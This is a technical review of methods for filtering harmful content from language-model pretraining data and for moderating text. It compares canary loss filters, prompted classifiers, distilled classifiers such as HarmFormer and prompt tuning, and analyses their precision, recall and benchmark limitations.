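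If a page on nerve agents has a perplexity of 12 under the ordinary model and 8 under the canary, its score is log(12/8), or about 0.41. A recipe might have a perplexity of 6 under both and score zero. The canary's perplexity alone would have ranked the recipe as more dangerous, because recipes are easy to predict. Chen and colleagues made one canary by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents and the other by putting harmful documents in the prompt of a model without safety training.

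FastText is a much simpler classifier that learns a vector for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages the vectors in a document and classifies the average. It works much like a blocklist in which every term has a learned weight, and some terms count as evidence that a text is harmless.

The last method is string matching on named entities, the names of particular things such as a pathogen or a chemical agent. Chen and colleagues listed names that call for extra caution and scored each document by how densely those names occurred, as in the density rule described earlier.

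| Method | What it runs on each document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Named-entity matching | A word search | Lowest |
| FastText | An average of word vectors | Orders of magnitude below the small model |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku | Moderate |
| Written prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | High |
| Loss comparison, fine-tuned canary | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without fine-tuning | High |
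| Loss comparison, prompted canary | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without harmful examples | High |

### A test set made by a language model

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of the model without safety training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues also used. The prompted classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. Chen and colleagues left out the entity matcher because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

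This test is easier than filtering the web. Every document answers an exam question in Claude's style, and the two classes differ in which exam the question came from. Web data also contains news reports about chemical attacks, forum threads, and long manuals with one dangerous page. The top-scoring classifier was the model that had written the documents, which may have given it an advantage.

The F1 scores are also a poor guide to precision on real data, where harmful documents are much rarer. If half the test documents were harmful, a classifier with 94% precision and 94% recall would flag 6% of the harmless ones. If one document in a thousand were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce about 64 false alarms for every correct flag. The real ratio is probably much better, because most web pages have nothing to do with chemistry or biology, but it can't be calculated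 from the F1 score.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining dataset, so Chen and colleagues used the fine-tuned classifier instead. They read samples of what it flagged and found that these matched the information they wanted to remove. This suggests good precision but leaves recall unknown.

### Adding a second classifier in parallel or in series

Chen and colleagues then tried two additions to the fine-tuned classifier. They ran the entity matcher in parallel, so a flag from either one was enough to remove a document. They ran the prompted classifier in series, to check the documents that the fine-tuned classifier had flagged.

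At fixed thresholds, adding a second classifier in series can't raise recall and may lower it, because the second classifier only rechecks documents the first one flagged. Adding one in parallel can only raise recall. If the first classifier flags 90 of 100 harmful documents, the second may catch some of the other 10, although it may also flag more harmless documents. A series can still raise recall indirectly if clearing false alarms lets the developer lower the first classifier's threshold.

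To compare the filters, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. They repeated this at several thresholds and compared each model's score on WMDP with its score on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, which test the harmless ability that suffered most when a filter removed too much.

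The entity matcher brought no consistent improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the harmful text containing the listed names. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful documents, the classifier catches 90 and the matcher flags 60. If all 60 are among the classifier's 90, adding the matcher leaves recall at 90%. If the two make independent errors, the matcher catches six of the ten documents that the classifier missed, and recall rises to 96%.

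This does not show whether a keyword search is useful as a first stage, as it was for O'Brien and colleagues, because here the classifier read every document, so the keywords could not save any computation. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much of the harmful text the classifier would catch contains none of the listed terms, which a developer needs to know when considering a keyword stage.

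The series arrangement did worse than the fine-tuned classifier alone, and WMDP scores were slightly higher than with no filtering. Since the prompted classifier could only return documents to the dataset, it must have returned most of the documents from which the model had learned the answers. The rise could be due to chance or to the replacement documents.

Anthropic has had more success with a series design for screening conversations with its chatbot. A classifier that uses little compute flags liberally, and a stronger one checks its flags before the system refuses a request. The second check is worth having because users notice false alarms in a live service. In pretraining, a false alarm usually removes one page out of hundreds of millions, while a wrongly cleared document stays in the training data.

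### Why the best scorer failed

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The test scores may not carry over to real pretraining documents, which differ from the synthetic ones. The definition of harm may also be too subtle to convey in a simple prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples.

The test was a poor guide because synthetic documents differ from real ones, but that difference alone does not explain why only one of the classifiers failed. The fine-tuned classifier ran on the same real documents and still worked. Either its training examples were closer to real pages, or learning from examples made it better at identifying what to flag.

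The prompted classifier may also have been right. Since WMDP mostly tests proxy knowledge, a paper on growing viruses in the laboratory could help a model answer the questions without breaking any rule in the constitution. A classifier that applied the rules strictly would clear the paper, and the WMDP score would stay high. Chen and colleagues did find harmful information in the flagged samples they read, which counts against this explanation, but they do not say how many they read.

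Experts could distinguish these possibilities by labelling a few hundred real documents that the fine-tuned classifier flagged and the prompted one cleared. If most were harmless under the constitution, the prompted classifier was working as intended and the benchmark rewarded removing more than the rules required.

If most were harmful, two further tests would help to find the cause:

- Rewrite the missed documents as tidy exam answers with the same content. If the prompted classifier now flags them, the form of real documents was the problem.
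- Leave the documents as they are, and revise the prompt using some of the experts' labels. If the classifier then does well on documents that played no part in the revision, the original prompt had not specified the harm well enough.

Both tests could succeed, since the two explanations are compatible. The labelled sample would be useful whatever the outcome, because at least one part of the comparison would then use real documents instead of the synthetic test set.

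### How large a reduction 33% is

Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier alone as their final filter. At a threshold of 0.939, it lowered a medium-sized model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so they measured the reduction from there:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's advantage over random guessing was a third smaller than the unfiltered model's, which is the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report. Its accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower, or 29 fewer correct answers per thousand questions. If each model guessed at random whenever it hadn't learned the answer, the unfiltered model had learned about 116 answers per thousand and the filtered model about 77.

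The effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy a margin of ±0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 22% to 44%. They also appear to have picked the threshold from the same results they report, which tends to exaggerate an effect somewhat. For comparison, the Deep Ignorance filters removed between a third and a half of the advantage over guessing on that paper's multiple-choice test.

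They checked five harmless abilities: prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and the chemistry and biology part of MMLU. They scored prose and code as 2 minus the ratio of filtered to unfiltered perplexity, so a rise in perplexity from 10.0 to 10.2 would score 0.98, a loss of 2%. None of the abilities fell significantly at the chosen threshold, though the mathematics results were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. A model this weak on WMDP may also do little better than guessing on MMLU's science questions, in which case the test could easily miss a small loss.

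The model was also far weaker than current ones. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, gives scores of 88% to 90% for three leading models on the biology part of WMDP. A model that strong might work out some of the missing facts from related science, and an experiment on a model that scored 33.7% cannot test that.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) later tested a range of model sizes and found that filtering works better as models grow. It also found that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents reduces unwanted abilities by the same amount and does less damage to other abilities.

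Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes research by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants a version for vetted virologists has to train a second model. The researchers added a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject and let only that group learn from text on the subject. Deleting the virology group then removes what the model learned about virology. This worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the effect of deleting a group grew with model size. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models. They also warn that some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge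 for any method to separate.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Developers say much less about the filters for the models they release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification", but does not specify what the classifiers look for or how much they remove. According to the same document, Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Any weapons filter Anthropic applied therefore left the model with dangerous knowledge, and the company relies on safeguards that act when someone uses the model.

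The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, on a form with a question about removing illegal material. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 answers this question in one sentence, listing "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, mentions filtering pornographic and violent content and child sexual abuse material.

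OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is the most specific about method. It lists keyword-based rules, model-based classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. But it says only that OpenAI's measures "may include" these, and does not state whether the keywords and classifiers work in series or in parallel. None of the three summaries mentions weapons information. This is only weak evidence that the companies do not filter it, because the question concerns illegal content and much hazardous science is legal to publish.

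OpenAI's system cards have become less informative on this point. In August 2026, OpenAI described "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks" for GPT-5.6. A month later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) named only reducing personal information as a purpose of filtering. It also attributed part of the model's better behaviour to changes in the composition of the pretraining data, but didn't describe those changes.

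OpenAI gave a clearer account for an older release, the open-weight gpt-oss models it published in August 2025. It said then that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data, using the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half.

Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to filter, but Reflection left filters for individual harms to future training runs when it trained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data.

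Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites the experiments by Chen and by O'Brien as promising early results, but treats removing dangerous abilities by filtering data as an open research question. The company, which also releases open-weight models, argues that much dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific protocols and results that a model learns from particular documents. It accepts that a capable model might still work out what a filter removed.

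## A written prompt revised against labelled pages: Microsoft's web filter

Chen and colleagues suspected that their prompted classifier failed partly because a simple prompt could not convey a subtle definition of harm. At Microsoft, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) put more work into their prompt. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, they wrote rules for classifying web pages, revised them against pages that experts had labelled, and used the final prompt to label three million pages. They then trained a small classifier on those labels. They did not use a keyword stage, so the case shows what a written prompt can do without one.

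### Three labels instead of two

Mendu and colleagues label a page toxic if it promotes a harm or helps someone commit it, topical if it discusses the harm neutrally, and safe if it is unrelated to the harm. They apply these labels separately to five kinds of harm: hate and violence, sexual content, illegal activities, self-inflicted harm such as suicide and eating disorders, and "ideological harm", which covers misinformation and conspiracy theories.

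One of their topical examples is a BBC Earth article on why some people believe the Earth is flat. It shares much of its vocabulary with pages arguing that the Earth is flat, so a blocklist would probably treat the article and those pages alike. A developer would want to keep the article, because a model that had read nothing about conspiracy theories could hardly explain what is wrong with them.

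### A first stage that is also a prompt

Mendu and colleagues needed expert-labelled pages to test a prompt. Harmful pages are rare on the web, so experts labelling random pages would have spent most of their time on harmless ones. The researchers therefore used a separate high-recall prompt to have OpenAI's GPT-4o flag any page with even a remote connection to one of the five harms. This narrowed one million random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to about 50,000.

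This stage does the same job as a keyword stage, but it saved the experts' time rather than computation, because GPT-4o had to read all one million pages.

Mendu and colleagues report that the high-recall prompt caught all of the roughly 200 test pages. They had collected these pages with search engine queries about each harm while they were still working out their labels. By the rule of three, no misses in 200 pages puts the miss rate below about 1.5%, but only for pages of that kind. Search engines favour pages that are plainly about the query. A long forum thread that turns to methods of self-harm halfway through is harder to find with a search and harder for a classifier to flag. The researchers do not report checking any of the 950,000 pages that the prompt discarded.

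Their later figures suggest that the high-recall prompt discarded many relevant pages. The final prompt labelled 4.1% of a million Common Crawl pages toxic and 3.4% topical, which comes to about 75,000 pages if the groups do not overlap. The high-recall prompt was meant to catch both groups and more, but it had flagged only 50,000. The totals would match only if about three-quarters of the topical pages were also toxic for some other harm. If the overlap is small and the two samples are comparable, the high-recall prompt caught at most two-thirds of what the final prompt would flag, though the final prompt also makes mistakes.

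### The 491 test pages

Mendu and colleagues picked pages on every topic in their scheme from the 50,000 candidates and added some unrelated pages, for a test set of 491. Harmful pages that the high-recall prompt had missed were unlikely to be included, so recall on this set does not account for them.

Two Microsoft experts, each with more than five years' experience of judging such content, labelled every page independently. They then discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. Mendu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

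alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the labellers agreed no more often than they would by chance. The experts' alpha was 0.77, so they disagreed 23% as often as chance predicts. About a third of the test pages are toxic. Two people who each called a random third of the pages toxic would disagree on about 44% of them, so if the alpha measures agreement on whether a page is toxic, the experts disagreed on roughly 10% of the pages.

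### How the prompt was revised

Mendu and colleagues call the final version the Topical and Toxic Prompt (TTP). They developed it by running successive drafts on GPT-4o and rewording the guidelines, which focus on the difference between discussing a harm and promoting it. They also added worked examples and told the model to reason step by step before answering, and found that both helped. They do not publish the scores of earlier drafts, so the gain from revision is unknown.

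The final scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers revised the prompt to improve its performance on the same test set they used to score it. They also mention a held-out development set, but do not explain how they separated it from the test pages.

A second test makes it unlikely that TTP's score on web pages comes mainly from overfitting. It used 1,680 short texts that OpenAI has published with human labels for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. On these, TTP had a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.80, close to its F1 of 0.83 on web pages. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, reached an F1 of at most 0.70, even when the researchers gave it OpenAI's category descriptions and two examples of each. Because the texts are short, the test doesn't measure how well TTP finds one bad passage in a long page.

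### Scores for each harm

The scores below compare TTP's toxic labels with the experts' labels on the test set.

| Harm | Toxic pages in the test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
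| Toxic for any harm | up to 167 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The overall F1 is higher than four of the five F1 scores for individual harms, probably because it doesn't penalize confusing one harm with another. If GPT-4o labels a racist conspiracy theory as ideological harm and the experts label it as hate, the page counts as a miss for hate and a false alarm for ideological harm, but as a success overall. The overall score is the right one for someone who only wants to remove toxic pages. It corresponds to about 35 missed pages and 20 false alarms, which together make up 11% of the test set. The experts seem to have disagreed with each other at a similar rate.

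Some of the separate scores are based on very few pages. For self-inflicted harm, the prompt found 10 of 12 pages, a recall of 0.83 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.95.

Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak results for hate and violence to what they call reporting pages, such as a news story that quotes a politician's racist remark without endorsing it. Under their rules, the story counts as topical because its purpose is to inform. GPT-4o has to work out whose view the hateful words express, which is harder than recognising them.

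This explains the false alarms better than the misses, which were more common. TTP missed about 17 of the 43 hateful pages and wrongly flagged about 10 others. News-style writing could also explain the misses if it led GPT-4o to classify hateful pages as reporting, but the researchers do not break the errors down.

### Letting a model revise the prompt

Developers can also automate the revision. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which starts with a basic prompt and between 100 and 300 labelled examples:

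1. Split the examples into a training half and a validation half.
2. Run the prompt on the training half and collect the examples it gets wrong.
3. Give a language model the prompt and those errors, and ask it for improved versions.
4. Score the new versions on the validation half and keep the best.
5. Repeat up to three times, then score the winner once on separate test examples.

The last step keeps the reported score honest, because the test examples have no influence on the wording.

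Automatic revision tends to make prompts longer by adding exceptions. *ELPO* (2025) prints a one-line prompt, "Is the following text hate speech?", beside the long lists of rules that optimisers produced. Under those rules, profanity and personal insults count as hate speech only if they target someone for belonging to a protected group.

Exceptions of this kind make a classifier flag less. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 4,000 hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. Models given only short definitions of each harm flagged far more of the randomly chosen posts than the human labellers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

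The gains from automatic methods are often modest. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested a system that researches a type of harm on the web and drafts a moderation policy for use as a prompt. On OpenAI's moderation texts, the system raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 with one small model and from 0.810 to 0.831 with another. It helped most with violence, harassment and self-harm, where short definitions leave many cases undecided, and made almost no difference for sexual content.

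Adding labelled examples can have a larger effect, at least on an old model. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), a few examples raised GPT-3.5's F1 score for detecting hate speech in Latin-alphabet Urdu from 0.67 to 0.86. Newer models may need examples less. Majumdar and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.5 did about as well with written rules (0.60) as with past moderation decisions (0.59), and using the decisions took about three times as much time and money.

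### The same prompt in other models

Mendu and colleagues also gave TTP to three other models and scored them on the same web pages.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled to 32 billion parameters | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

With Gemini 2 Flash, the prompt did about as well as Perspective API, a ready-made toxicity scorer that needs no prompt and had an F1 of 0.63. Most of the loss was in recall. The distilled R1 found about five of the toxic pages. It might have failed so completely because its answers were in a format that the scoring program could not read, but Mendu and colleagues do not investigate this.

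The researchers attribute the drop to having tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, but the other models may be worse at this task with any prompt. To separate the two explanations, they would have had to run an unrevised prompt on every model or revise TTP separately for each one.

Other researchers have made that comparison on other tasks, testing each model with its ordinary prompt and with one optimised for another model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested eleven models on logical inference between sentences and found that prompts optimised for one model lowered the others' accuracy by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such transfers helped, 16 hurt and two made no difference. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that transferred prompts usually beat the original ones, but the improvement was smaller than on the model they were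 optimised for.

These average effects are all far smaller than the 19 to 77 points that separate GPT-4o from the other models in Mendu's test. A prompt's gains often fail to carry over to other models, but the prompt rarely makes their results much worse. The weakness of the other models, or a formatting failure, probably explains much of the gap.

Current models still score differently when they follow the same rules. On Majumdar's random posts, of which 2.7% were harmful, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60, the open-weight Gemma 4 scored 0.52 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 0.41. On posts Bluesky had already flagged, they all scored 0.92. Most of those posts were harmful, so false alarms could not lower the score much.

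Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's judgments, even when the model stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to judge chatbots' replies to harmful requests. For one chatbot, the share of replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Most of the variation came from prompts that differed only in phrasing, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator".

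Changing the prompt's wording moved verdicts on copyright by up to 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, and chemical and biological harm moved by 4.3. Wording may matter most where the definition is vague, in which case verdicts on "ideological harm" would also be sensitive to it. Zhang had no human labels to compare the verdicts with, so the experiment can't show which prompt is best.

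### How much of the web is toxic

Mendu and colleagues ran TTP on a million pages each from Common Crawl and two pretraining datasets derived from it, C4 and FineWeb.

| Dataset | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

Sexual content accounts for 2.2% of pages in Common Crawl, more than half of the toxic share. It falls to 0.5% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb, and Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower toxicity of both datasets to keyword filters such as C4's word list. For each of the other four harms, FineWeb has a higher toxic share than Common Crawl. One possible reason is that FineWeb's filters remove many shopping sites, which leaves proportionately more pages about news, health and law, where these harms can come up.

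These figures are the shares of pages that GPT-4o labelled toxic, and labelling errors could change them a good deal. If the prompt wrongly flags 1% of non-toxic pages, nearly half of C4's 2.1% is false positives. The test set has too few pages unrelated to any harm, only about a hundred, to rule that out. Even if the prompt flagged none of them, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

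The prompt can mislabel ordinary text. To test how models continue web text, the researchers had TTP label the continuations. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), the conference version, includes a continuation that TTP labelled toxic, although it completes a review praising a doctor for not having the "'I know everything' attitude that doctors can have".

Comparisons between the datasets are also uncertain, because the prompt's errors may affect them unequally. If all of its roughly 20 false alarms in the test set were topical pages, it would mislabel about one topical page in ten. That would account for about one percentage point of FineWeb's 3.9% but only a third of a point in Common Crawl, which has far fewer topical pages. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found the same problem in social science. It examined 37 labelling tasks and estimated how often LLM labels would lead a researcher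 to a wrong statistical conclusion. For several tasks the risk was above 50% even though the labels had an F1 above 0.93. It recommends that researchers report every combination of model and prompt they tried.

### HarmFormer and the errors it inherits

Majumdar and colleagues paid $26 to $49 to run Gemini 3.5 on 4,000 posts, or about a cent per post. At that price, classifying a pretraining set the size of the one in Deep Ignorance would cost several million dollars.

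For filtering at that scale, Mendu and colleagues distilled TTP into HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters. They took a sample of the three million labelled pages, removed most of the safe ones to balance the classes, and trained the model on about 253,000. It has five outputs, one for each harm, which each classify a page as safe, topical or toxic. Its input limit is 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Doubling the limit from 512 raised F1 from 0.83 to 0.85, so some of the evidence of harm came after the first 512 tokens.

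HarmFormer's 0.85 isn't directly comparable with TTP's 0.83, which was measured against human experts. GPT-4o also labelled the 14,000 pages in HarmFormer's test set, so the 0.85 measures how well HarmFormer matches TTP. HarmFormer would score 1.0 if it reproduced all of GPT-4o's labels, including the mistakes.

A rough calculation suggests that HarmFormer's recall against the experts' labels is below 81%. Of 100 pages that the experts would call toxic, TTP finds 79. HarmFormer flags 81% of the pages that TTP calls toxic, which would be about 64 of those 79. To reach 81% recall against the experts, it would also have to flag 17 of the 21 pages that TTP missed, even though its training labels mark pages like those as non-toxic.

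HarmFormer learned from TTP's labels, so close agreement with TTP doesn't show that it is accurate. On self-inflicted harm, HarmFormer matched TTP with an F1 of 0.88, but 7 of the 17 test pages that TTP had flagged for this harm were false alarms according to the experts' labels. On hate and violence, HarmFormer's F1 against TTP was only 0.51. Mendu and colleagues found that most of HarmFormer's false alarms were reporting pages, which they attribute partly to TTP's own errors on such pages.

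The only published comparison of HarmFormer with human labels uses OpenAI's short texts, where its F1 was 0.73 and TTP's was 0.80. Mendu and colleagues report no test of HarmFormer on the 491 expert-labelled pages, though running one would have taken almost no extra work.

Collecting more labels from the same teacher would not solve this. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split the expected error of a distilled classifier into two parts:

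error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

Here P is the correct label probabilities, P_S is the LLM's, and P̂ is the small classifier's. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term is the LLM's error, which stays the same however many pages it labels. The second term is the classifier's error in copying the LLM, averaged over possible training sets, and it shrinks as the training data grows.

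Lu and Smith also measured the effect by training the same small model on human labels and on labels from a 7-billion-parameter LLM. The task was to separate hate speech from merely offensive tweets. Macro-F1, which averages F1 over the classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones, was 75.2% with human labels and 56.5% with the LLM's. On film reviews, an easier task, the difference was less than one point. HarmFormer probably loses less because its teacher, GPT-4o, is much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model, but it also has to make a subtle distinction between reporting hate and promoting it.

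A distilled classifier can match or outperform its teacher, since training can average out the teacher's random mistakes. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used a guard model with 8 billion parameters to label about 97,000 prompts, then trained much smaller models on those labels. They tested the teacher and students on separate examples that the teacher had not labelled. One student wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for the teacher, though the teacher did better on one set of clearly worded prompts. Without independent labels, the researchers could not have known whether a student that disagreed with the teacher had improved on it or failed to copy it.

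Lu and Smith recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding some human labels. They ran the LLM several times on each tweet with different examples in the prompt, and used human labels for tweets where the LLM's label changed. Macro-F1 rose from 56.5% to 74.1%, about one point below the score from training on human labels alone. The repeated runs cancel much of the intended saving from distillation, and the method misses errors that the LLM makes every time.

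## Prompt tuning with few labelled examples: the PaLM and T5 experiments

Mendu and colleagues reworded a prompt by hand, using labelled pages as a guide. In prompt tuning, a training algorithm uses such labels to adjust a soft prompt instead. Two groups tested this method on offensive and hateful text in 2023. One group, Mozes and colleagues at Google, found that 80 training examples could be enough to match classifiers trained on thousands. If that held generally, even a small forum could build a classifier for its own rules.

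### How a soft prompt is learned

When a soft prompt of k vectors stands in front of a text of n tokens, the model's layers receive

p₁, …, p_k, e(x₁), …, e(x_n)

where e(x₁) is the stored vector for the text's first token and p₁ to p_k are the soft prompt, P. Training looks for the P that minimises the cross-entropy loss on the labelled examples:

loss(P) = −Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | P, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text, yᵢ is the word that stands for its correct label, such as "yes" or "no", and θ is the model's weights. If the correct answer is "yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, that example adds −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, to the loss. A soft prompt that raised the probability to 0.8 would cut this to 0.22. The algorithm repeatedly calculates how each number in P affects the loss and adjusts them all slightly to lower it, without changing θ.

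Mozes and colleagues used ten vectors for most of their tests. In PaLM 62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, each vector has 8,192 numbers, so training adjusted 81,920 numbers, about one for every 757,000 parameters in the model. In T5 XXL, an older Google model with 11 billion parameters, the vectors are half as long, so training adjusted 40,960 numbers.

Training still takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to run every example through the whole model and trace the error back through every layer. Each run took Mozes and colleagues one to four hours, and they estimate that repeating all their final experiments would take 76,800 hours of processor time.

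At two bytes per number, PaLM's weights take up 124 gigabytes and a soft prompt takes up 164 kilobytes. A company can therefore load the model once, store a soft prompt for each policy, and put the right one in front of each text as it arrives. With ordinary fine-tuning, it would need a separate copy of the model for every policy.

The drawback is that nobody can read the policy. Training starts from the vectors of common words but can move them anywhere in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and almost no point in that space corresponds to a word. Looking up the nearest word to each vector may not help, because the model may respond quite differently to the word than to the vector. A moderator who disagrees with a classification has no rule to check, and can correct the classifier only by changing the examples and training again.

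### What 80 examples achieved

Mozes and colleagues tested soft prompts trained on 10 to 2,000 examples, half of them harmful, and averaged the results over three random samples. Their hardest single-sentence test used offensive sentences that people had written to get past an existing classifier. Three other tests used conversations, in which a reply may be offensive only because of what came before it. The table gives F1 scores. "Examples in the prompt" means PaLM with 6 or 12 worked examples and no training. The BERT column gives earlier results from a small model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 24,000 examples.

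| Test | BERT | PaLM, examples in the prompt | PaLM, tuned on 80 | PaLM, tuned on 2,000 | T5, tuned on 80 | T5, tuned on 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive sentences | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Sentences written to fool a classifier | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Human conversations | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Chatbot conversations, last two turns | – | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
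| Chatbot conversations, last four turns | – | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

On the sentences written to fool a classifier, PaLM with a soft prompt trained on 80 examples beat BERT by ten points. PaLM had already matched BERT without training, given at most a dozen examples in its prompt. Much of the reduction in labels therefore came from using a far larger model, and prompt tuning added the ten points. On the plainer offensive sentences, training a soft prompt on 80 examples did no better than putting a few in the prompt.

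T5 learned almost nothing from 80 examples. Mozes and colleagues say that with little data it tended to predict the more common label. Its score of 0.18 is what a classifier would get by flagging every sentence if a tenth of them were offensive. With 2,000 examples T5 matched PaLM on the adversarial sentences, but the extra examples did not help on the chatbot conversations. The researchers conclude that prompt tuning becomes much more useful as models grow. This is plausible, since a soft prompt can only use abilities the model already has, but two models of different designs are weak evidence for a trend.

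The method also used more labels than the 80 training examples. After each pass through those examples, Mozes and colleagues measured the loss on 500 other labelled examples, and they kept the version of the soft prompt that had the lowest loss. A forum with only 80 labelled comments would have had to guess when to stop training or set aside some of the 80 for this check.

Harmful examples are also hard to find. Mozes and colleagues tuned soft prompts on comments from a Canadian newspaper's website, which crowdworkers had labelled for traits such as hostility and sarcasm. Only 2.1% of the training comments contained an unfair generalisation about a group. Finding the 40 positive examples for a balanced set of 80 would mean reading about 1,900 comments chosen at random.

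They measured performance on these comments by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With 80 examples, PaLM beat a BERT model fine-tuned on the whole collection on three of the seven labels, tied on one and lost on three. With 2,000 examples, it beat BERT on all seven, with AUCs between 0.77 and 0.90.

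One experiment did use only a small dataset, 150 answers that the researchers wrote to questions on controversial subjects. They trained soft prompts to recognise whether an answer was neutral, covered several viewpoints and was well explained. With 80 training examples, PaLM scored within two points of human annotators, or slightly above them, on all three criteria. That left at most 70 answers for testing, too few to establish such small differences.

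### Balanced test sets and written prompts that failed

He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Prompt Once*, tested prompt tuning on smaller models and five datasets of hateful or offensive posts. They compared it with a written prompt that asked whether the text contained "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language". These are the average F1 scores:

| Model | Soft prompt | Written prompt |
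|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 0.583 | 0.111 |
| GPT2-large | 0.795 | 0.145 |
| T5-small | 0.766 | 0.165 |
| T5-base | 0.805 | 0.169 |
| T5-large | 0.772 | 0.630 |

The gap for T5-small mostly reflects how poorly this model follows instructions, so it is not strong evidence against written prompts. He and colleagues balanced every dataset so that half the posts were toxic. On such data, an F1 of 0.165 means that the model found only about one toxic post in ten. A classifier that labelled every post toxic would have scored 0.667, higher than any of the five models scored with the written prompt. A fairer comparison would use a model that can follow a written policy, which He and colleagues did not have.

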